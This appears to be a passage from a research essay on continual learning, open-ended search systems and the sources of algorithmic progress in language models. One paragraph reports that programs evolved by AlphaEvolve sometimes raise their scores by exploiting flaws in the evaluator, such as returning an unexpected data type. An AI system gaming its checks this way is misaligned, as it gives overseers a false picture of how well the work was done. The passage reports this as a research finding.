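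| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With notes alone, the model's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned, but with the better memory, extra reasoning made almost no difference. At the high reasoning setting, changing the harness nearly doubled the score and cut the cost by more than half. With the weights fixed, better memory software helped more than any amount of extra reasoning that ARC Prize tried.

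But this was hardly a new learning algorithm. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and the Standard harness removed that reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When that model could keep its reasoning and condense its history, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the same games. ARC Prize replied, according to the news site The Decoder, that fair comparisons need one standard setup without company-specific features.

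The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent is harder to interpret, because the two scores come from different models. Their developers have not published how much compute went into training them, or how much practice they had with similar games. Hidden test games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but they don't rule out general training in this kind of puzzle. More compute, better algorithms and more suitable data could each account for much of the gain. A public contest on the same games would better test algorithms at fixed hardware, since its entries run under strict compute limits, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

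Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. It gives 99.95 percent for GPT-6, so these scores are probably comparable with Astra's score of 99.9 percent, not its score of 62.7. Three companies passed 97 percent within ten weeks, which suggests that Astra's success didn't depend on a rare discovery.

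Astra also needed little experience. On 96 percent of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person who finished, based on tests of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could solve the games. The result is good evidence that a machine with enough prior training can learn something new from as little practice as a person, who also draws on earlier learning. But Astra used far more energy than a person. ARC Prize calculates that the electricity a brain uses in one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, while Astra's cheapest run through the whole set of games cost $17,332.

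The programs around a model can also improve its learning in other ways. In July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a system called Tycho as scoring 100 percent on the public games, at a cost of $2,986. Tycho can generate a program that simulates the game, check the simulation against what has happened, and use it to plan. Its score is less reliable than Astra's because anyone can tune a system on the public games.

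In all of these results, the models' weights did not change during play, so nothing carried over from one game to the next unless a program saved it as text. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the system impressive but considers its robustness the key unknown, and he suspects it will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

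A robot test from November 2026 somewhat supports that suspicion. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes nine language models that controlled a simulated humanoid by writing programs. Each model could practise a task five times and save instructions for itself. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra. All nine could steer the robot around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in the rack.

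Most of the trouble was with grasping, which a child learns through thousands of attempts and would find hard to put into words. Written notes work much better for the rules of a game. But some of the problem is in the software that connects the model to the robot. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better controls raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from 5 out of 10 attempts to 10 out of 10, and cut the processing cost per attempt from $164 to $13.

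### Moving experience into the weights

The most direct alternative to notes is to keep training the network while it reads, which researchers call test-time training. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a language model that works like this:

1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens and predicts each one before seeing it. It can look back directly at only the last 8,000.
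2. The program measures the error of these predictions and changes some of the weights slightly to reduce it: W_new = W_old − η × g. Here W stands for the weights, g is the average gradient, which shows how the error changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step.
3. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights.

In Tandon and colleagues' network, only the last quarter of the layers change during use. They gave each of these layers an extra part that stays fixed, to protect what the network learned earlier.

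They also changed the training before release so that the model learns starting weights that predict well after a series of updates, whereas an ordinary model learns weights that predict well without further updates. On each training text, the model makes the same kind of updates it will make during use. This training is an outer loop on a very small scale.

The largest model had 3 billion parameters. With a context of 128,000 tokens, it predicted text slightly better than a standard model that uses the full context, and processed it 2.7 times as fast. Part of the advantage in prediction came from the starting weights, since it appeared before the first update. But the updates also mattered, because a model with access to the same limited stretch of context and no updates predicted text worst of all the models tested at that length.

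This kind of memory keeps the gist but loses details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in 128,000 tokens of text, the standard model found it 99 percent of the time and their model only 6 percent. A learner that worked this way would still need to write down exact details, such as telephone numbers.

Learning during use requires only modest extra arithmetic. Calculating adjustments for a network normally takes about twice as many operations as making the predictions, so adjusting a quarter of the layers increases the computation needed to read a text by roughly half. Training before release was a bigger problem, taking 3.4 times as long as usual with texts of 8,000 tokens, which is about the length developers use for most of their training. Some of this delay occurs because the fastest available software for a standard part of the calculation can't handle the new method.

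Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, argue that a standard language model has only two extremes, with attention that responds to every token and weights that never change after training. They designed a network with parts that update at several speeds in between. The fast parts adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slow ones keep what they learn for longer, so the network can partly recover what a fast part has lost. They combined this with a component that learns its own rule for changing itself and called the result HOPE.

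HOPE's developers tested it on learning a new language, answering questions about new documents and recognising new classes, among other tasks, and call the results promising. The amount of computation such a design needs depends on how much of the network is learning. If every part calculates adjustments for every token, the network does about three times as much arithmetic as it would if it only read the text.

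A learner that changes its own weights for years also has to avoid damaging them. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which applies the same idea to images, controls the size of each update and proves that repeated updates will not amplify a disturbance. This addresses one source of instability but doesn't ensure that the learner keeps what is useful. No test of these methods has come close to the length of a childhood. The longest texts in Tandon and colleagues' experiments held about a week's worth of a child's words.

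### Serving a thousand users

A model that learns from each user needs different weights for each user, which makes it much more expensive to run. Suppose 1,000 people use a model with 100 billion parameters at the same time, and each receives 20 tokens a second. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 100 GB. Suppose each chip holds 140 GB, reads 4 terabytes (TB) a second from its memory, and performs 10^15 FLOP/s.

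Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP. The 1,000 users need 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in total, which is four chips' worth of arithmetic. If everyone shares the same weights, the chips can compute all the users' next tokens in one batch. They read each weight once per batch and use it 1,000 times, so they read only 100 GB per batch, or 2 TB a second.

If each person's model has different weights, the chips have to read each copy separately. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, but the memory needed and the amount of data read from it grow a thousandfold.

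| Weights | Memory | Read each second | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | 0.1 TB | 2 TB | 4 |
| Individual add-on of 0.1% | 0.2 TB | 4 TB | 4 |
| 12% individual | about 12 TB | about 240 TB | about 86 |
| All individual | 100 TB | 2,000 TB | about 714 |

With fully individual weights, the service needs about 180 times as many chips as with a shared model, and it uses less than 1 percent of their arithmetic capacity. The 12 percent row uses the proportion from one of Tandon and colleagues' models, in which 88 million of 760 million parameters changed during use. Even at that proportion, the service needs more than twenty times the hardware of a shared model.

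The example leaves out the computation for learning and the memory for each person's conversation. Conversation memory would add to every row and narrow the gap between the rows. A company could also move the weights of inactive users to cheap storage, so only active users' weights would take up space on the chips.

Small add-ons require almost no extra resources, but they can hold less information. When Tandon and colleagues changed only three of their model's 24 layers, it could not make full use of long texts, but it could when they changed six. Small add-ons don't automatically prevent forgetting either. In the Meta experiment, training one still reduced the score on old questions by 71 percent.

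These costs matter most to a company with many customers. A single robot that learns from its own experience needs only one set of weights, which would fit on one chip in this example. A laboratory with a good algorithm for lifelong learning could therefore test it without an enormous computer. But the cost of running separate weights for each customer gives companies a reason to prefer notes and shared weights, which may partly explain why lifelong learning has progressed slowly.

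### New ideas or more scale

Several prominent researchers think a shortage of ideas now limits progress. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an "age of research". He argued that the supply of training text is finite and that models generalise much worse than people do, so they can pass difficult tests and still make elementary mistakes in practical work. He thought a hundred times as much compute would make a difference but wouldn't transform the models. He imagined a powerful AI that, like a very quick student, would start without knowing every job and learn each one by doing it.

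Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn what a person would say instead of what happens when they act. He argues that without a goal in the world, they have no measure of success during use. Dohare, Sutton and their colleagues concluded that the standard way of adjusting weights isn't enough for a network to keep learning, and that it also needs random changes that keep renewing it.

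In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He wants a learner that can apply more compute to more of its own experience, and he considers human text the wrong thing to scale.

Yann LeCun argues that much of what a small child knows about the physical world was never written down. Predicting every detail of a video would waste effort on things nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree moves. He wants systems that learn a world model of the important features and use it to plan.

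Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known defender of the opposite view, having argued that continual learning may not be a barrier at all. Training on enough different tasks could produce a model that picks up most new work from its context. A context of a million tokens already holds as much text as a person would take days to read, and engineers can make contexts longer without first discovering how a child learns.

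The record on ARC-AGI-3 supports his case. ARC Prize (2025) still held that AGI, or human-level general AI, would need new ideas. Within a year, three companies had achieved nearly perfect scores on the test using language models whose weights stay fixed during use. ARC Prize had designed the test to expose what AI could not yet do. It calls the results meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

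But larger models by themselves did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, and scores rose substantially only after developers found ways to make models reason at length before answering. That change can be seen as an improvement to an existing method, as Amodei's side might argue, or as the kind of idea Sutskever is asking for. The two sides disagree about whether more improvements of that size will lead to a system that learns for years.

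ARC-AGI-3 is evidence for Amodei's position when the learning fits in a context window. It provides little evidence about Sutton's, because the weights did not change and each game was short. A fairer test would have to last long enough for notes to become inadequate, such as a year of physical work in which each new skill depended on skills the robot had learned months before.

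## Systems that set their own tasks: compute used and where progress stops

A year of learning in which each skill builds on earlier ones requires more suitable tasks than anyone could write in advance. Children invent many of their own. A girl who can stack two blocks tries three, and once she can build a tower she may turn it into a garage. Researchers have tried for more than thirty years to build systems that do something similar, but many of these systems stopped producing anything new after a while. Better hardware would help if the computer was too small, but if a system still produces nothing new when run for longer, the problem is in the algorithm or the environment.

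### What counts as open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. The observer watches a series of artifacts, such as designs, skills or game strategies, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. An open-ended series meets two conditions:

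- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is an artifact T′ further on that is harder to predict, so E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. E stands for the average over chance.
- Learnability: seeing more of the series makes any later artifact easier to predict, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because nothing surprises an observer who has learned what noise looks like. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because seeing one channel doesn't help the observer predict the next. AlphaGo's successive strategies met both conditions for expert Go players, but only within Go. The players learned from the strategies and still lost to later versions. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text fails the novelty condition for any observer who can learn everything in that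 collection.

Nobody can watch a system forever, so Hughes and colleagues also describe systems as open-ended up to some time horizon. Checking whether that horizon gets longer with more compute can show whether hardware is the limit.

### The common loop

Most of these systems repeat the same steps:

1. A program makes a new task or design, usually by changing an old one.
2. It checks whether the candidate is worth keeping. A task should be neither trivial nor impossible for the current learner, and a design has to work.
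3. The learner practises the task, or the program measures how well the design performs.
4. An archive stores the result. It also keeps some that are not the best so far, because they may lead to something better.
5. The program picks an entry from the archive and starts again.

The systems differ in what varies, what decides which candidates survive, and how much each test costs.

### Digital organisms

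The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990. He filled a computer's memory with short programs that copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for space and processor time. Ray did not score the programs, so those that copied themselves best became more common. An ancestor of 80 instructions gave rise to parasites of 45 instructions, which used their neighbours' copying code, and then to hosts that resisted them. After that, new kinds of program became rare. Ray later spread Tierra over a network of computers, hoping that richer surroundings would set off an explosion of complexity, but this did not happen.

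The early Tierra experiments used very little compute. If Ray's first computer ran 10^7 instructions a second, a month's run came to about 2.6 × 10^13 instructions, and a current AI chip performs that many operations in a fortieth of a second. Tierra's early plateau is therefore weak evidence about what search can do with today's compute. But computers became vastly faster in the following decades, and no published Tierra run has shown lasting growth in complexity.

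Avida, a later system of the same kind, gave its organisms extra processor time if they performed any of nine logical operations. In a 2003 experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues, the hardest of the nine evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only the hardest one, it evolved in none of 50. The easier operations had helped populations evolve the hardest one, but the researchers had chosen those operations, and a population that could perform all nine had no further tasks to master.

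### Obstacle courses and playgrounds

POET, which a team at Uber introduced in 2019, evolved its tasks, which were obstacle courses, together with the simulated two-legged walkers that learned to cross them. It changed a course slightly, for example by widening a gap, and kept the new version only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also sometimes tried walkers on each other's courses. Some walkers learned to cross very difficult courses this way, although training directly on those courses failed. A run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

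Hughes and colleagues point out that POET must stop once its walkers can cross every terrain its settings can describe. Enhanced POET, from 2020, used small evolving neural networks to generate a much wider range of landscapes. Its developers counted the courses that were new when they appeared and were later solved by some walker. In the original POET, this count levelled off because the system had run out of terrain, so a bigger computer would not have helped. The count was still rising with the new terrain at the end of a run of about twelve days on 750 cores. At 10^10 operations a second per core, that run took about 8 × 10^18 operations, far less than training even a small language model takes today.

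DeepMind's XLand is a three-dimensional virtual world in which a program generates the landscape and rules of each game. In 2023, an agent called AdA trained in a version with 25 billion possible tasks, and the training program favoured the tasks from which AdA could learn most. AdA kept gaining new abilities for about a month before novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues think that with ten times the compute, AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended, because of the limited variety of tasks and the size of its network.

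The two limits affect each other. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which introduced AdA, increasing network size beyond 42 million parameters made performance worse when every task took place in an empty room. When the landscape varied, performance kept improving with network size up to at least 75 million parameters. The extra hardware needed to train a larger network therefore helped only when the surroundings varied enough.

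### Tasks written by language models

OMNI-EPIC, from 2024, uses a language model to generate varied tasks by writing the code for new simulated worlds and tests of success. A language model also compares each proposed task with similar ones in the archive and rejects the dull ones. An agent then learns the accepted tasks by reinforcement learning, using the DreamerV3 algorithm. Filtering tasks with a language model addresses an old problem in the field, which is that a program can easily measure whether a task is different but not whether a person would find it interesting. Hughes and colleagues argue that language models have learned what interests people from human text.

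OMNI-EPIC can describe far more tasks than POET, but nobody has published a test of how long it keeps producing new ones that an agent can learn. In the longest demonstration, it generated about 200 tasks, and its developers assumed an agent could learn them without training one. A large company could afford a full test. If each task took as much compute as DreamerV3 used to find diamonds in Minecraft, which was at most 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, all 200 would take at most about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1/400 of the compute used to train GPT-4.

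### Evolving programs

Other systems search for better ways to do a task that a person has set. They are open-ended in a weaker sense, because they invent solutions but not tasks. However, their developers have published better records of the compute they used. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, from Google DeepMind. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate program. A language model reads some earlier programs and their scores, then proposes changes. A database keeps good programs of different kinds.

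AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method of the previous 56 years. It also sped up one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut their total training time by 1 percent.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used smaller language models and needed millions of proposals, each tested within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, so each test can take about 100 hours of computing. A million 20-minute tests and 3,300 tests of 100 hours both come to about 330,000 hours, although an hour costs more on an AI chip than on an ordinary processor. Better proposals make much longer tests possible, and they come partly from stronger language models, which took a great deal of compute to train.

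In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. On one easy problem, 20 parallel threads beat the published record much sooner than two threads did, but used more language-model calls in total. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one and still beat the record for a few dollars, so extra compute can make up for a weaker model on some problems. On a harder problem, however, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

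The search itself often takes little compute. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) covers 121 runs of open systems similar to AlphaEvolve. A typical run of 100 rounds reads and writes about 2.2 million tokens. With a 100-billion-parameter model, this takes about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP, or less than eight minutes on one AI chip at full speed, excluding the tests. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system that works with freely available models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

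Longer runs may add little. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), an open version of AlphaEvolve worked on a prediction task where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. It reached 0.850 by the tenth evaluation and peaked at 0.862 by about the thousandth, a gain of 0.012 from about a hundred times as many evaluations. However, the data may not have allowed a much better score.

### Agents that edit themselves

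The Gödel machine, a theoretical proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines its own failures, chooses an improvement and makes it in its own code. The new version enters the archive if it can still edit code.

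The first agent solved 20 percent of the tasks it tried from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50 percent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, most of which probably went on testing. At the reported price of $350 for 60 tasks, testing each of the 80 agents on 10 tasks cost about $4,700. About half of the agents passed, and testing those on 50 more tasks cost about $12,000. Together these tests made up about three quarters of the total, not counting the longer tests that the best agents got.

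Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions for comparison:

| Version | Best SWE-bench score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | about $22,000 |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | not reported |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | about $10,000 |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | about $10,000 |

Keeping only the latest agent removed nearly all of the improvement, because one bad edit harmed every agent that came after it. In the full system, scores along the best agent's line of ancestors twice fell below a parent's score and then recovered. Compute could still explain part of the gap between the versions, because the full system cost more than twice as much over its 80 rounds. But when the first agent made every edit, progress slowed early, and a larger budget would probably not have fixed that.

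The language model inside the agent never changed, which may eventually limit what the system can achieve. Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents retrain it because that would take too much computation. If each of the 80 rounds included training a model like GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the run would take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4's training. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the existing system would keep improving in a longer run.

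Several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine change the search instead of making it larger. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by all its descendants, since a mediocre agent may have excellent ones. Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the edits, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine used fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

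Recent gains on difficult software tasks look smaller. *AgentEvolver* (2026) reports that a strong agent solved 600 of 731 tasks (82 percent) with self-improvement and 578 (79 percent) without it. The records omit the total compute used, so readers cannot calculate the gain per unit of compute. They also omit the results for each task, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

### Which runs stopped and which were still improving

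The systems fall into three groups, and AdA belongs partly to two of them:

- Tierra, the original POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine without its archive stopped or nearly stopped, and longer runs would probably not have helped. AdA also levelled off, partly because it was running out of new kinds of task.
- Enhanced POET and the full Darwin Gödel Machine were still improving when their runs ended, and AdA gained from a larger network when its worlds varied enough. Compute limited these systems over the range that their developers tested.
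- For OMNI-EPIC with real training, and for the Darwin Gödel Machine well beyond 80 rounds, nobody has published the test.

A plateau is stronger evidence than continued improvement, because a system that is still improving after two weeks may plateau later, as the original POET did after improving at first.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo ratings to compare an ordinary coding agent with two methods that evolve solutions. One of these methods was more than 300 points ahead of the agent at about 100,000 tokens, but its lead shrank as both used more. Later in the runs, each tenfold increase in compute added at most about as many points as the one before. For people, each tenfold increase in effort added more than the last. People seem to build on their earlier progress in a way that these methods do not, and more hardware alone would not give the methods that ability.

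*Position* (2026), an essay arguing that language models should improve through this kind of evolution, reports a more hopeful result. Its system, A-Evolve, improved with every increase in compute tested, while a rival method soon levelled off. Using a larger model as the editor also helped, because smaller ones more often misidentified the cause of a failure. But these results cover a limited range of compute budgets. The rival's plateau is also another case in which the benefit of more compute depended on the algorithm.

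### Compute as the price of not designing by hand

Jeff Clune, who helped create POET, OMNI-EPIC and the Darwin Gödel Machine, argued in 2019 that searches like these may be the fastest route to general AI. He called them AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs), which would search for network designs, learning rules and training environments all at once. His main reason was the historical pattern that Sutton also described in *The Bitter Lesson*. He also thought that researchers working by hand might have to discover hundreds of parts of intelligence and then make them work together.

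Clune accepted that the search would take a huge amount of compute, though he hoped for far less than evolution used. On this view, researchers use compute instead of designing an intelligence by hand, and this trade-off improves every year as hardware gets cheaper.

The main objection is that these searches have succeeded only where people built in a rich set of possibilities and a test that takes little compute. Lenski and colleagues chose the intermediate tasks in Avida. AlphaEvolve's users write the evaluator, and Georgiev and colleagues found that the system sometimes does poorly when the score does not rise smoothly towards a good solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that some programs score higher by exploiting flaws in the evaluator, for example by returning an unexpected type of data, and somebody then has to notice and fix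 the evaluator.

In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) criticize the range of possible tasks as well as the tests. They argue that existing systems mostly vary tasks within one environment or one family of generated games. An agent may reuse a whole skill in a similar situation, but it rarely breaks the skill into parts that it can recombine in a different kind of world. A child who has learned to count blocks, by contrast, can soon count stairs. If this argument is right, using more compute to generate obstacle courses will mostly make agents better at walking.

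Testing a learner that develops like a child also takes a very long time. A twenty-year childhood at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would take one AI chip about 175,000 hours, or 1,750 times as long as AlphaEvolve's 100-hour tests. At Byrnes's upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s, it would take 175 times as long as those tests. Running 3,300 such childhoods would take between 0.4 and 4 times the compute of the largest training runs of 2025, so a leading company might be able to pay for them.

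The company would still need an evaluator that could identify promising learners. The Darwin Gödel Machine saved money by dropping agents that failed their first ten tasks, but a child-like learner's flaws may not show for years. Language models can now generate endless environments for such learners, but nobody has yet found a quick way to tell which learners will keep developing in them.

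## How far past algorithmic progress depended on scale

A laboratory that can't afford to train thousands of child-like learners could wait for algorithms that need less computation. How long it would wait depends partly on whether improvements work at every size of training run. An improvement that reduces the compute needed for both small and large runs can replace hardware, but a developer still needs the hardware for very large runs to benefit from one that helps only at that scale. Language models provide the best record of which kind of improvement has been more common.

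### From halving times to yearly factors

Researchers usually measure an algorithmic improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. They choose a level of performance and work out how much training compute the old and new algorithms each need to reach it. If the old one needs 3 × 10^20 FLOP and the new one needs 10^20, the gain is 3.

Researchers often express the pace of algorithmic progress as a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed result to fall by half. With a halving time of h months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year. If it halves every 8 months, there are 12/8 = 1.5 halvings a year, so the yearly factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A result that took 10^24 FLOP would then take 3.5 × 10^23 a year later and 1.25 × 10^23 after two years.

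Hernandez and Brown (2020), whose study of image classifiers Cotra relied on, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. That is about five and a half halvings in seven years, or a factor of 1.7 a year. In 2024, Ho and colleagues examined hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8 months, a factor of about 3 a year. They put the total gain at about 22,000-fold.

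Anson Ho later reviewed the newer estimates for Epoch AI and found them high but very uncertain. Some researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and draw a line through them. With so few models, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year. Others fit a statistical model of compute, time and performance. Ho's 2024 paper did this but assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

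The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI. MIRI estimated how quickly developers found ways to match an earlier model's capability with less compute. The median reduction across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights was 60-fold.

Matching an existing model can be much easier than building a better one. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Such comparisons normally leave out the compute used to train the teacher, which distillation still requires.

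A much lower figure comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance on fixed text as fast as possible. The starting point was a model of GPT-2's size and general design. Spread over 2019 to 2026, the reduction in compute is about 1.6-fold a year.

| What the estimate covers | Factor per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | not given |
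| Main training of language models, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Catching up with earlier language models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 for the following year |
| All training, including post-training (Ho's best guess) | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Small language models with fixed text and size, 2019–2026 | 1.6 | not given |

Ho himself finds the high figures puzzling. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have risen a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs are not that different.

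### Removing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system or replace it with an older version. They ran these on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters; nearly all large language models use this kind of network. For each component, they measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss.

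| Newer method | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights, in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Representing a word's position by rotation | 1.44 |
| A newer function for the artificial neurons' output | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the size of the training steps | under 1.05 |

The gains were small, and they did not fully add to one another. If their effects multiplied, four of the changes made since 2017 would together have given a 3.55-fold gain. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, they measured only a 1.33-fold gain. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might work worse than it did in a Model T. Reversing one change at a time therefore exaggerates what each change contributed.

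They also compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. At this small scale, the whole change from LSTM to modern Transformer accounted for a factor of 7.9. Adding rough figures from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and a design called mixture of experts brings the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

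### Two changes that became more valuable with scale

To explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each kind:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows.

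| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with methods from around 2017 | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the later improvements save a similar share of compute at any size. The LSTM's exponent is lower, so it falls further behind as training runs grow. Setting the first two curves equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match the older Transformer:

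gain ≈ 7.7 × 10^(−5) × C^0.33

| Transformer's training compute | Extra compute for an LSTM to match it |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6 times |
| 10^17 FLOP | 29 times |
| 10^19 FLOP | 130 times |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1,300 times |

The Transformer's efficiency gain over LSTMs roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a developer had spent several years training larger and larger versions of a 2017 Transformer, with a thousand times the compute by the end and no new ideas. The algorithm would seem to have become ten times more efficient compared with LSTMs.

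The other change of this kind was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute for larger models. The Chinchilla research corrected this in 2022, recommending that model and data grow equally. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived, the correction makes almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP but reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The reduction is about 60-fold at the size of GPT-4's training run, because the old advice would have meant training 10 trillion parameters on only 300 billion tokens. Nobody knows how many developers followed that advice, so the saving in practice may have been smaller.

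Gundlach and colleagues break down the gains for a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, as follows. The last column gives each part's share on a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers, under the 2020 advice | 352 | 72% |
| The Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
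| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale therefore account for 88 percent of the gain. Ho's 22,000-fold figure is still 6.5 times larger than the 3,360-fold total. Better data, other innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap. Over the same eleven years, a 3,360-fold gain averages about 2.1 times a year, and a 22,000-fold gain about 2.5 times.

For a developer with little compute, algorithmic progress was much slower. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law implies for hardware in ten years.

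These results also make any single rate of progress hard to interpret, because the rate depends on which model is the baseline. In a mixture of experts, only some parts of the network process each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume that such a model always needs half the compute of an ordinary Transformer. Under this assumption, as training runs grow, a series of mixture-of-experts models improves by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs but does not improve compared with ordinary Transformers.

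### How reliable the extrapolation is

The LSTM experiments ended at about 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond them. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction. Even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every case, so their share is more reliable than the total.

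The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings might improve the LSTM's exponent, which would make the Transformer's advantage depend less on scale.

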